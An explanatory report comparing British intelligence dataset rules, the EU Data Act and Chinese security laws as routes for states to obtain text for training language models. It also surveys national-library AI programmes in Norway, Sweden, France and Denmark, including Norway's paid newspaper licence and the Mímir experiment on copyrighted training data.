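British law lets intelligence agencies hold large datasets about members of the public, EU law lets public bodies demand data from companies in exceptional circumstances, and Chinese law lets security agencies require any organisation to help them. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for investigations and crises, and none of them mentions training a general language model.

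### British bulk personal datasets

A bulk personal dataset is a collection of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services. Under Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ need a warrant to keep and examine one. A minister issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. A newspaper archive would normally count as a bulk personal dataset because it names thousands of people whom the agencies have no reason to investigate.

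The agencies complained that these rules slowed their AI work. David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, reviewed the Act for the government in 2023. According to *UK intelligence agencies seek to weaken data protection safeguards*, he heard that data scientists were frustrated at spending months on warrants for "standard open-source training data". Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records him telling the Lords that the agencies had used machine learning for many years, for tasks such as translation and converting images to text. These tools are much narrower than a chatbot, but the complaint suggests that the agencies thought they needed a warrant to hold training data.

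Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, endorsed lighter rules for less private datasets, with conditions. The government agreed that the existing safeguards were excessive for some datasets. According to the explanatory notes to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, those safeguards went beyond what the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

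The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) added Part 7A, in force since October 2024. It covers datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. An agency must consider whether the people concerned made the data public or agreed to its publication, how widely known the data are, and whether others have already used them. It must also consider whether an editor controlled the publication, which makes newspapers more likely to qualify. But a long newspaper archive also contains the names of crime victims and reports of convictions that most readers have forgotten, so part of it might not qualify. Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, asked the government to set clearer criteria and thresholds for deciding which datasets qualify.

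The head of an agency, or an official acting for them, grants the authorisation. They must consider it necessary for one of the agency's functions and proportionate to its aim. A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve it, but reviews only whether the dataset meets the privacy test, not whether the agency needs it. In urgent cases the agency can start before approval, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide. An authorisation normally lasts 12 months, and the agency can renew it.

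An agency can also obtain approval for a whole category of datasets and then add new ones without going back to a commissioner. The Act lets the agency define a category by how it will use the data. "Published text for training language models" might therefore be a valid category, provided every dataset in it met the privacy test.

Part 7A authorises an agency to "retain" and "examine" a dataset. Training could count as examination, since the software processes every article, but the Act does not settle the point. Purpose is a clearer limit, because a model that helps analysts read foreign news would serve an intelligence function, while a tutoring model for schools would not. GCHQ has a statutory role in advising the government about languages, so officials might try to use that role to justify a translation model for the whole civil service. A general chatbot would be hard to justify in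 the same way.

If an agency discovers that part of a dataset is too private for Part 7A, it must stop using that part as soon as reasonably practicable. Work it has already done under the authorisation remains lawful. An agency that found such articles in its corpus after training would therefore have to stop using them, but Part 7A does not expressly require it to retrain the model.

### Obtaining and copying the text in Britain

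Part 7A removes a privacy obstacle for an agency that already has the text or can get it elsewhere, for example by buying it, but it does not require publishers to hand over anything. The 2024 Act also added Part 7B, which covers datasets that a third party holds, whether or not the agency pays for access. An agency might therefore examine articles in a publisher's database without storing its own copy, but only if the publisher gave it access.

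A supplier that shares data voluntarily has some legal protection. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone disclose information to an intelligence service to help it carry out its functions, despite duties of confidence or other restrictions on disclosure. A database company could therefore pass on a newspaper's articles even if its contract with the newspaper required secrecy. The British Library might argue that it could do the same with deposited works, but a court could well decide that a general permission to disclose information does not override the specific ban on transferring digital deposits.

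Copyright is a separate problem. Under section 50 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an act does not infringe copyright if it is "specifically authorised by an Act of Parliament", unless that Act provides otherwise. An agency could argue that Part 7A authorises it to retain and examine electronic files, which is impossible without copying them. This argument is good for storing and searching a dataset but weaker for training, because Part 7A mentions neither copying nor building models. Parliament could also have dealt with copyright expressly, as it did for activities that the deposit regulations permit.

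Section 48 of the 1988 Act lets the Crown copy some works that people send it in the course of public business. But the section generally excludes works the owner has already published, so it would not cover a newspaper.

If the training infringed copyright, the publisher could seek damages from the Crown. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 prevents courts from granting an injunction against the Crown in such a claim, though they can declare that the publisher's rights were infringed. This resembles the American rule, which leaves a copyright owner with a claim for money. But the publisher would first have to discover what the agency had done, because publishers receive no notice. Agencies report on their Part 7A datasets to the Secretary of State, and Parliament's intelligence committee receives information about the categories.

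### The EU's Data Act

Under Chapter V of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, companies must hand over data to public bodies that can show an "exceptional need" for it. National and local public bodies can use this power, as can the European Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies.

One such need is a public emergency, such as an epidemic, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack. An authority must have officially determined or declared the emergency, and the body requesting the data must be unable to obtain them in time by other means under equivalent conditions. It can request personal data, but should do so only if non-personal data are not enough.

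Outside an emergency, a public body can demand only non-personal data, and only if it cannot carry out a specific public task without them. The law must expressly provide for the task, which could be producing official statistics. The body must first have exhausted its other options, including offering to buy the data at market rates and relying on existing duties to supply them. Legal deposit is one such duty, so a ministry that wanted newspapers would have to try the national library first. Public bodies cannot make non-emergency demands of small companies.

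It is less clear whether Chapter V covers newspaper articles. The Act defines data as any digital representation of "acts, facts or information", including recordings, which is broad enough to include an article. Its rules on data from connected products expressly exclude "content", but Chapter V has no such exclusion. A publisher could argue that legislators had operational records in mind, such as a phone company's figures on how people move, and did not mean to create a new route to published works.

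No judge or regulator has to approve an ordinary domestic request in advance. The public body must explain in writing what it wants, why, for how long, and with whom it will share the data. The request normally appears online. A company can refuse or ask for changes if it does not control the data, if another body has already obtained similar data for the same purpose, or if the request does not meet the legal conditions. The company has five working days to do so in an emergency and 30 in other cases. If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute goes to a national authority. When a public body wants data from a company in another member state, that country's authority examines the request first.

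Larger companies must supply data for an emergency response free of charge. Small companies can charge the cost of complying plus a reasonable margin. Larger companies can do the same in most non-emergency cases. Suppose a large publisher spent €40,000 exporting an archive that it could license for €2 million. Outside an emergency, it could recover the €40,000 and a margin, but not the €2 million, because compensation under the Act is not payment for the data itself.

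### Training under an exceptional need

A ministry that wants to build a national language model would probably fail the test for exceptional need. The Act's preamble describes such needs as unforeseeable and limited in time, unlike needs that officials can plan for. A national AI program takes years of planning, and the model needs updating afterwards. The request would also have to be specific and proportionate, and a demand for every article a newspaper has published would be hard to defend on either ground. Outside an emergency, the rule on personal data would be another obstacle, since articles stripped of people's names would be a poor source for a model meant to provide information about the country.

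A smaller model might qualify in an emergency. During an epidemic, a health ministry might ask newspapers for recent local reports to train software that spots outbreaks. Chapter V could apply if the ministry could not buy the reports in time and the software would help with the response. The ministry could share the reports with non-profit researchers working on the same problem. It would have to erase them once it no longer needed them for that purpose, but the researchers could keep their copies for up to six months after the ministry erased its own.

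Even then, the ministry would need a separate right to copy the articles. The Data Act leaves copyright law unaffected, including the 2019 directive with its exceptions for text and data mining. Under the Act's preamble, companies should not use their special EU right in databases to block a request, but the preamble contains no similar statement about copyright. The ministry might rely on a national copyright exception for public security, which EU law allows member states to adopt. A research organisation could instead receive the articles under the Data Act and mine them under Article 3 of the copyright directive, but it would still have to follow the Data Act's rules on what the data may be used for and when it must be erased.

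The Data Act offers publishers little protection from a state competitor. A public body may not use the data it receives to develop a competing "connected product or related service". The Act defines these as devices that collect data, such as cars, and the digital services that help them work. The ban would not normally cover a chatbot that answers questions about the news, even though it competes with newspapers.

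### The proposed limit to emergencies

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting Chapter V to public emergencies, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A June draft of the member states' negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let public bodies demand data to respond to an emergency or to support recovery afterwards. Recovery requests could cover only specific non-personal data, and public bodies could not send them to small companies. If this narrowing became law, a ministry with a long-term AI program could no longer make even the weak argument that it cannot perform a public task without the data.

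Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February. Negotiations on the final text can begin only once Parliament has done so, so the existing Chapter V still applied in December 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft from two parliamentary committees would add provisions on overseeing the Data Act. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) wants a tighter definition of "public emergency", which would matter more if an emergency became the only ground for a demand.

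The same package could make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl reports that the member states want to let companies do so when they have a "legitimate interest", subject to people's right to object. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, also lists easier AI training among the Council's aims. This change could help a developer use the names in a newspaper archive, but it would not provide access to the archive or a copyright licence.

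### Chinese intelligence and data laws

China's laws impose much broader duties to help the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. State security, police and military intelligence agencies can ask for this help. After obtaining approval and showing identification, their officers can also read or collect relevant files and materials. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

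The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific about data, which it defines as any record of information in electronic or other form. Article 35 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. An organisation that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the article does not require approval from a court.

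The powers in China's Data Security Law and National Intelligence Law could easily cover a newspaper archive if an agency wanted to find out who had written about a military base. Demanding the same archive to train a model would be harder to justify under the Data Security Law, which requires a national security or criminal purpose. A model for intelligence analysts might meet that requirement, but an education model would not. The National Intelligence Law is vaguer, because intelligence work under it includes informing major national decisions. Both laws require agencies to act lawfully, and the National Intelligence Law forbids them to exceed their powers or infringe the rights of citizens and organisations. The protection this gives a publisher depends on whether the publisher could challenge a demand in practice.

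Neither law mentions a right to train AI models on the data an agency collects. China's copyright law may partly fill this gap. Under Article 24, state organs may use published works within a reasonable scope to perform official duties, without permission or payment. The use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. A model for a ministry's own officials would therefore qualify more easily than a public chatbot that competed with newspapers. Because the exception applies to state organs, a private company that wanted to keep the corpus for its own products would need another legal basis.

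However, China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers that offer such services to the public in China to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property rights. The rules do not apply to companies, research institutions and similar bodies that build models without offering them to the public. An intelligence agency's internal model would therefore probably fall outside them, but a company that turned the same model into a public service would have to comply. The rules do not specify whether data that the state obtained by compulsion would be a lawful source for the company.

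There is little evidence of how these laws are used in practice. The National Intelligence Law became well known abroad because Western governments feared that it could force the telecoms company Huawei to help Chinese spies. Huawei said it had never received such a request and would refuse one. That dispute was about access to foreign networks, and there appears to be no public record of a Chinese agency using either law to take a publisher's archive for training data. But Chinese intelligence agencies disclose little about their demands, so the lack of a record is weaker evidence that none has done so than it would be in the EU, where public bodies normally have to publish requests under Chapter V.

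China may also have less need to use legal compulsion. The state or the Communist Party controls the country's newspapers and book publishers, so officials can often obtain an archive by telling its owner to hand it over. Legal powers matter more with private companies, such as online platforms that hold large collections of articles and books.

### The newspaper under each system

The table applies these powers to the publisher in the earlier example, which refuses to supply its paywalled archive.

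| Power | Who may use it | Must the publisher hand over the archive? | May the state train on it? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Part 7A | MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | No | Possibly for intelligence work; copyright position uncertain | None under Part 7A |
| EU, Data Act, Chapter V | Public bodies and EU institutions | Only for an exceptional need | Only with a separate copyright basis | Usually costs plus a margin; large firms get nothing in an emergency |
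| China, National Intelligence Law | State security, police and military intelligence agencies | Probably, if relevant to intelligence work | Possibly, under the copyright exception for official duties | Compensation for property losses |
| China, Data Security Law | Police and state security agencies | Yes, for national security or criminal investigations | Possibly, under the same exception | None specified |

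A British education ministry could not use Part 7A, and building a school chatbot would not become an intelligence function if the ministry asked GCHQ to obtain the archive. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers requisition property during an emergency, but emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and a lack of good training data is not the sort of sudden threat the Act covers.

An EU ministry could demand the archive only in unusual circumstances, and a larger publisher could point out that the ministry had years to negotiate a licence or change the law. A Chinese security agency would have the best chance of getting the files. China's education ministry would need another legal basis, because neither security law gives the ministry its own power to demand them.

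### Inspecting data and building a model

Inspecting an archive differs from training on it largely in purpose. If an agency suspects that smugglers are using a particular port, it can request articles that mention the port, search them for names and delete the files when the investigation ends. A judge or regulator can compare the request with the investigation and exclude irrelevant articles, such as those about football. But a general model benefits from the football articles too, and nobody can list in advance all the questions that officials will later ask it. Requiring each item to be necessary for a specific task therefore works well for inspection but badly for general training.

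When a British authorisation expires, the agency needs a new legal basis to keep the dataset, while an EU body must erase data once it no longer needs it. Neither law has a rule for models trained on the data. The state could argue that it may keep a model's weights because they are no longer the data it obtained. This argument is fairly convincing if the model learned only general patterns of language. But if officials can still extract whole articles from the model, a court would have good reason to find that the state had not erased them.

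## State-backed training corpora: who has pooled what, and on what terms

The national libraries of Norway, Sweden, France and Denmark train language models or supply text to those who do. None of them appears to have used a security or emergency power to get the text. Publishers already have to deposit their works with these libraries, so the libraries' legal problem is usually getting permission to use them. Norway pays newspapers for that permission. The Swedish and French libraries rely on the EU's copyright exception for research, and the Danish library has contributed historical and public data to the country's main model project.

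### Norway's digitised collection

The National Library of Norway started turning itself into a digital library in 2005, long before chatbots created demand for its collection. Brygfjeld (2025), who advises the library on AI, reports in *A National Library, Language Models and Recilience* that it had digitised 95% of its books and 85% of its newspapers, but only 22% of its moving images. More than 150 people were working on digitisation.

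*Årsrapport 2025*, Nasjonalbiblioteket's annual report, lists 1.55 million objects digitised that year. An object can be a book, a newspaper or an hour of radio. About 418,000 of the objects came from other archives, libraries and museums. The library also received 80% of newly deposited material in digital form, which gave its staff more time to scan older works.

The library's software misread many scanned Sámi books and newspapers because the Sámi languages have letters that the Norwegian alphabet lacks. A model trained on those files would have learned the errors, so the library developed new text-recognition models that identify the letters much more reliably.

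Some of the library's text raises no copyright problem, and anyone can download it. Its open Norwegian Colossal Corpus held 6.9 billion words in 2024, according to MBL, the association of Norwegian media businesses. That is about 170 times the length of the Encyclopædia Britannica. Another open corpus, Målfrid 2025, has 2.4 billion tokens from government websites, in both written forms of Norwegian (Bokmål and Nynorsk), three Sámi languages and English. But works whose copyright has expired are old, and government websites are written in official language. The library needed newspapers and books still under copyright to get modern Norwegian prose on every subject.

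### From AI laboratory to supplier of models

The library opened an AI laboratory in 2018 to improve its own services. Five data scientists and researchers worked there at the time of Brygfjeld's talk. One of their projects concerned the library's bibliography of works about the Sámi. Librarians had been ordering books from the stacks and reading them to decide which to include. The laboratory proposed training a model on the existing bibliography to pick out likely candidates, so librarians would only have to read those.

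Rights holders unintentionally gave the laboratory a larger role. According to the library's technical report, Nasjonalbiblioteket (2024), their organisation demanded in November 2023 that the government compensate them for the use of their works in training generative AI. The government wanted evidence before any negotiation, so it asked the library to find out whether copyrighted text improves Norwegian models and to propose a way of paying for it. The library ran the experiment, called Mímir, with the University of Oslo and the technical university NTNU, and concluded that such text was valuable.

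In 2025 the library took on parliament's assignment to train, update and publish Norwegian and Sámi language models. Brygfjeld describes the models as free for unlimited use in society. The library received money for computing and for 10 to 12 new posts, which would bring its AI staff to about 20. The state also told it to seek agreements with rights holders so it could publish the models lawfully.

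The two sides had agreed on the principles in late 2024, including which works to cover, who could use them and how to license the finished models. They held separate formal talks for newspapers and books in 2025. The newspaper talks succeeded first.

### The newspaper agreement

The library and Kopinor signed the newspaper agreement on 19 December 2025. MBL had negotiated it and would administer it, according to Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026). The full text, Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), sets a fee of 45 million kroner for 2026, rising with consumer prices after that. The fee is about eight kroner per person in Norway, or 5% of the library's ordinary operating budget in 2025. This is large for Norwegian collective licensing, since Kopinor's collective payments to MBL totaled about 6.5 million kroner in 2025.

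In return for this payment, the National Library of Norway may copy the text of Norwegian newspapers into a training corpus and use it to train general language models. The library says on its website that the articles must be at least a year old when it publishes a model, so the cutoff moves forward with each release. The delay protects the newspapers' sales of fresh news. The permission does not cover photographs, illustrations, sound, video, magazines or the specialist press. The library also may not train specialised models that could deliver news services.

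The agreement gives the library no right to share the corpus with third parties. A company that wants the articles must get permission from the rights holders, and the library must then help deliver the files. A ministry that wanted to train its own model would apparently have to do the same. The state has therefore bought permission for one institution to train, and everyone else receives only the finished models. Universities may train research models on the newspapers and share them on the library's terms, but only if the library has a separate legal right to give them the corpus.

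Kopinor can license only the works of rights holders it represents, but an extended collective licence extends the agreement to other Norwegian newspapers, provided that the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor for this use. If the law turns out not to extend the licence to rights holders Kopinor doesn't represent, the library and Kopinor split the cost of those rights holders' claims equally. Kopinor covers the cost of other claims over copying that the library has paid for and carried out as agreed, whereas a developer relying on a copyright exception has neither protection.

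A newspaper or other rights holder may withdraw its works before or after the agreement takes effect, but withdrawal afterwards applies only to future training. Rights holders can also list individual articles for removal, for example because they are defamatory or breach data protection law. The list is updated every three months, and the library must then delete the listed articles from the corpus. It does not have to retrain or recall models already trained on them. The same applies if the whole agreement ends, and models the library has already published stay in circulation. Under the ordinary notice rules, the agreement can end on 1 January 2028 at the earliest.

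The fee does not fall automatically when a newspaper leaves, but the library required that the remaining text be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If several large newspapers withdrew, the library could probably demand a lower fee or end the agreement.

Publishers also have a commercial reason to stay. The licence for the finished models bans services that replace newspapers, but exempts publishers that take part. A participating newspaper could therefore build a news chatbot on the library's model, but would need a separate deal to do so if it withdrew.

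Kopinor passed on the first payment in September 2026, as part of a record 263 million kroner for Norwegian rights holders, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. On 18 November, MBL's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) announced that the 45 million kroner was ready to be paid out. Kungl. biblioteket, Sweden's national library, examined the Norwegian agreement in a 2026 report on its own models and noted that MBL represents publishers, not the journalists, translators and other writers who produced the text, so how to divide the money between them is still partly unresolved. Kopinor also signed on behalf of the Norwegian Union of Journalists, which gives journalists a claim to be heard but does not set their share.

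### What users of the models may do

The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) allows anyone to download, change, sell and build on the library's models for free. It adapts Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, but its added restrictions mean the models don't meet the usual definition of open source.

Users may not intentionally recreate material from the training data, whether copyrighted text or personal data. They also may not offer a service whose main purpose is to summarise, copy or otherwise replace access to the licensed newspapers. A municipality could therefore use a model to answer questions about building permits, even if residents sometimes asked about local news, but a start-up that sold daily digests of the newspapers' articles would need a deal with the publishers.

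Anyone who passes on a modified version of the model must impose these restrictions on the next user. The restrictions also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the first. Without that rule, a company could evade them by imitating the model's behavior instead of copying its weights.

The ban on recreating articles is a legal restriction, so a determined user can still extract an article the model has memorised. The newspaper's remedy is to enforce the licence afterwards. The library has promised Kopinor to look for breaches, warn offenders and withdraw their licences if they persist. This is feasible for a public website but much harder when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the library cannot see what the company does with it.

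Read literally, the ban would also stop a researcher from testing how much the model has memorised, since that means trying to recreate training text. Research institutions could avoid the ban, because the newspaper agreement lets the library share models for their internal research without these licence terms. This exception would not cover independent testers.

### Borealis and its Google foundation

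The first models trained under the agreement, a series called Borealis, came out on 10 August 2026, and two ministers attended the launch. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reports that the library used copyrighted newspaper text in both basic training and fine-tuning, for models in Bokmål and Nynorsk.

The library made Borealis by taking Gemma, a family of models that Google lets others download, and continuing its training on Norwegian text. The library had no chance otherwise, according to its IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026), a commentary for Computerworld Norway. Gemma already has a general command of language and a great deal of knowledge, which the library would have needed far more text and computing power to reproduce.

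Nygård-Hansen supports the project but objects to calling it digital sovereignty. In his view, Norway has gained control over the Norwegian training data, how the library adapts the models and where people run them, but Google, an American company, still supplies the underlying model. His objection is fair, though Norway depends on Google less than it would if it rented a chatbot from the company. He ran one of the smaller Borealis models on his own laptop, and a hospital could do the same without sending patients' data to anyone. The dependence would matter most if Google stopped releasing new Gemma models, because the library would then have to keep improving an ageing one or find another supplier.

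Using Gemma as a base also fits poorly with the agreement's stated principles. The preamble says that global technology companies built generative AI largely through unlawful use of copyrighted works, and it presents the Norwegian models as an alternative grounded in Norwegian law. Yet a later clause says that the agreement does not affect any earlier training of the library's base models. Under this agreement, the newspapers are paid for what the library adds but not for any of their work that Google may have used to train Gemma, even though the state benefits from that training too.

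### The book agreement without a budget

Norway has chosen to pay for the use of books in AI training but has not provided the money. The library's current agreement with Kopinor, from 2024, covers about 400,000 digitised copyrighted books and similar publications issued up to 2005, which people with a Norwegian internet address can read online for free. Some rights holders have had their books removed. According to a Kopinor information sheet, the library may not use this agreement as a basis for training AI.

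That clause is the nearest thing to an outright refusal in the Norwegian case. Authors and publishers were willing to let the whole country read their books online, but would not allow AI training on the same terms. They negotiated over training separately, and Kopinor announced in its 2025 annual report that the two sides had agreed on the terms of use for books.

The agreement has not taken effect because nobody has funded it. The government's 2027 budget proposal, presented on 7 October 2026, includes money for a second year of newspapers but none for books. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), by the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the non-fiction writers' association, accuses the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, of abandoning her own project halfway. A year earlier, she had called the project important for protecting Norwegian language and culture.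 Parliament can amend the budget proposal.

The three argue that newspapers cannot substitute for books, which contain long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and a wider range of styles. They would gain from the payment, so their judgement of the books' value needs independent support. But they are surely right that the government has left its program in an odd position. The library still lacks a licence to train on its books, even though it has scanned nearly all of them and the owners have agreed to the training.

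A pending bill on the EU's mining exceptions could change the law during the negotiations. If parliament passes it, the library will be able to mine its books for research without consent or payment. Kopinor's chief executive, Hege Munch Gundersen, complains in the annual report that Norway is forcing outdated EU rules into its copyright law. The bill would weaken her members' bargaining position. It might also reopen the newspaper agreement, because either side can demand new terms, including a new fee, if the assumptions behind the agreement change materially.

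The library would still have reasons to pay. Releasing a model trained under the research exception carries legal risks, but the newspaper agreement expressly permits release. The agreement also protects the library against many claims. A government could do without these benefits if it wanted a model only for research, but it probably should not if it wants hospitals and businesses to rely on the model.

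### Sweden: permission without enough text

Sweden's national library, Kungl. biblioteket, trains its models under the EU research exception, so it needs no agreement with newspapers and pays them nothing. But it has digitised only 3% to 4% of its collection, and it cannot mine newspapers that exist only on paper.

Part of the gap comes from deposit law. A Swedish publisher that delivers a printed newspaper does not have to deliver the file it was printed from, so the library scans current newspapers that already exist in digital form. In 2021 a government inquiry proposed changing this, and officials were still considering the proposal in 2026. The library also cannot demand the subtitles of television broadcasts. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of hours of sound and video, and probably more than a million, have no accompanying text, so they are useless for training speech recognition.

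Its best-known success is KB-Whisper, a model that transcribes Swedish speech. It was trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings with subtitles or transcripts. The largest version made half as many word errors in Swedish as a comparable international model, which shows the value of pairing recordings with text. About 40% of the material came from parliamentary debates that the state had recorded, transcribed and published over many years, so this part of the corpus required nothing from newspapers or novelists.

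The library has published about 80 models, including those for speech and images. It releases their weights but keeps the training text in the building, because sending copyrighted works to another institution may count as making them available to the public. That normally requires a licence, and there are too many rights holders to ask. Each copy sent out would also make the collection harder to protect. The library therefore wants Swedish developers to share models and build on each other's results rather than share the data.

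This approach depends on the library's claim that its models contain no copyrighted material and cannot generate the text they were trained on. That is easy to believe of a model that only transcribes speech, but it would need testing for a large chatbot.

The library develops its models for research, but agencies and others have built them into systems for everyday use, and its 2026 report was about how to serve the public sector more widely. So Sweden may acquire a national model through a series of research projects without ever asking publishers to agree. To stop this, publishers would have to persuade a court that the library's work was no longer scientific research.

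The Swedish library estimates that it needs another 40 million kronor a year to expand its work for the public sector: 15 million for storage and computing operations, 15 million for developing models, and 10 million for digitising and preparing text. An official productivity commission had roughly estimated 50 to 100 million. The Swedish and Norwegian currencies are close in value, so Norway pays its newspapers about as much for permission as the Swedish library wants for all three purposes. Norway, however, had already paid for its scanning. Sweden has still not carried out any large national digitisation effort, although a 2021 inquiry proposed 800 million kronor over three years to digitise the collections of three heritage institutions.

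### France and Denmark

France's national library, the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), also relies on the research exception and has taken a position on whether legal deposit gives a library lawful access to works. The BnF belongs to ArGiMi, a consortium of public and private bodies that develops large French-language models with support from the state investment program France 2030. As part of that work, the BnF and the national audiovisual institute, INA, published a legal guide on 26 April 2026. Kungl. biblioteket quotes the guide at length.

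The guide concludes that deposit can give the library lawful access to works. No French statute establishes this, but the guide relies on the EU's highest court, which has accepted in principle that an institution may combine two copyright exceptions. The institution must then meet the conditions of both. French law already restricts the reading of deposited works to the library's premises, so the library may store and mine them only there.

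This considerably restricts a national AI program. A private partner in the consortium would have to bring its software to the library instead of taking the books to its own data centre, and the library would need enough computing power in the building to train a large model. Kungl. biblioteket says that its experts reached the same conclusions as the French guide, but it also reports that it can sometimes copy material for training on the EU's shared supercomputers as part of a research project. These positions are hard to reconcile for deposited works, unless Swedish law is less strict than French law about where the library may use them. The French guide was also written by two institutions that want to use the material, and a publisher could still challenge its conclusions in court.

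A Danish expert group distinguished more sharply between research and commercial use. The culture ministry appointed the group, which included a member from the Royal Library. In September 2025 it concluded that researchers have lawful access to material for text and data mining, and it recommended keeping the special exceptions for research. For commercial developers, it recommended more openness about training data, ways for rights holders to consent or opt out, and more collective licensing.

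The Royal Library has taken fewer risks than that reading would permit. It publishes datasets that are no longer under copyright, and Danish Foundation Models, a project of universities and companies, has used some of its historical and public data. This avoids disputes with living authors but leaves the model short of the contemporary books and journalism that Norway is paying for, unless the developers find them elsewhere.

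Libraries could also earn money by selling AI companies access to their collections. In CENL's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Cultural Heritage* (2025), Melissa Terras, a scholar of digital heritage, asks whether libraries can resist such offers when many are short of funds. She argues that more than half of CENL's national libraries receive legal deposit, so an attack on copyright is also an attack on them. Neither the Norwegian agreement nor the Swedish policy lets the library sell or give its copyrighted text to a company without the rights holders' permission.

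### Compulsion, purchase and avoidance

| Program | Text available | Legal basis | Can rights holders refuse? | Payment to them | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, open corpora | 6.9 billion words, plus 2.4 billion tokens from state websites | No copyright barrier | Not applicable | None | Anyone may use the text |
| Norway, newspapers | Most of the 85% that the library has digitised, once a year old | Negotiated licence, which the law can extend to non-members | Yes, for future training | 45 million kroner a year | Anyone may use the models, but not to replace newspapers |
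| Norway, books | 95% digitised | Terms agreed but not in force | They agreed to the terms | None in the 2027 budget proposal | Nobody yet |
| Sweden | 3–4% of the collection digitised | Research exception | No | None | Anyone may download the models; the text stays in the library |
| France | Millions of documents in the BnF's digital library | Research exception, combined with deposit and library exceptions | No | None under these exceptions | Deposited text only on the premises |
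| Denmark | Historical and public data | Mostly material free of copyright restrictions | Not applicable | None | Anyone may use the unrestricted datasets |

These governments have all used legal deposit to compel the supply of copies, but they differ in how they handle permission to use them. Norway has paid for permission to use newspapers, while Sweden and France rely on the research exception. Denmark's library has largely avoided the issue through its choice of what to give model developers, and the Chinese measures on public data also avoid it.

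Norway chose to pay rights holders partly on principle and partly because of its law. Kungl. biblioteket notes that Norway was the only country in its comparison with a special agreement, and the only one where the EU research exception did not yet apply. Rights holders had a strong bargaining position in 2023 because the library could not publish a model trained on their newspapers without their agreement. Norwegian ministers have since praised payment as a fairer way to build AI, but their treatment of the book agreement suggests that budgets limit how much they are willing to pay.

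No dispute in these countries has ended with a state overriding a publisher's explicit refusal to supply text for a national model. The Norwegian conflict began with a demand for money and ended in a contract for newspapers. Libraries in Sweden and France do not need publishers' permission, so publishers have had little opportunity to refuse, and the absence of open conflict is poor evidence that they consent.

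In Norway, therefore, the reluctant newspaper in the earlier example could withdraw and keep its articles out of future models, but it would give up the right to build news services on those models. In Sweden it could not withdraw, but its old issues might stay out of models for years because nobody had scanned them. In France, the library could train a research model on the newspaper's deposited issues against its wishes, as long as the text never left the building.

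## How much published text improves a model

Norway agreed to pay for newspaper text after its National Library measured how much such text improves a model. The text clearly improved models trained from scratch, but only slightly improved models built on a foreign one, which is the method Norway now uses. In English, developers seem able to do without text from most news publishers for general purposes. The benefit to a state of compelling access therefore depends on the language and on how it builds the model.

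### The Mímir experiment

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained on two collections of text. The base corpus had 40 billion words from sources including Wikipedia, other web pages and the library's unrestricted texts. The extended corpus added books and newspapers still under copyright, along with other restricted material, bringing the total to 82 billion words.

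The researchers trained four main models with 7 billion parameters each. Two started from random weights, one on each corpus. The other two had what the researchers call a warm start, beginning from the weights of Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mainly on English. Each model processed about 160 billion words, which is about four passes through the base corpus or about two through the extended one.

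To compare kinds of text, the team then took the base model trained from scratch and made nine versions of it, each with 10,000 more training steps on one selection of copyrighted works. The team also made four models by tuning the main ones to follow instructions. Tuning improved all four by similar amounts, so it did not make up for weaker pre-training.

*The Mímir Project* (National Library of Norway, 2024) tested the models on 28 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. The benchmarks covered nine skills, including translation, summarising, reading comprehension and knowledge of the world. The table gives the average gains it reports over the base model trained from scratch.

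| Training text | Words in that text | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extended corpus, from scratch | 82.1 billion | +6.73% |
| Base, then non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Base, then untranslated books and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Base, then non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Base, then fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

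Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain, twice as much as a larger collection of non-fiction books. Fiction made the model worse overall. The model trained on fiction wrote the most varied prose, but with the worst grammar and punctuation. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate known for very long sentences with few full stops.

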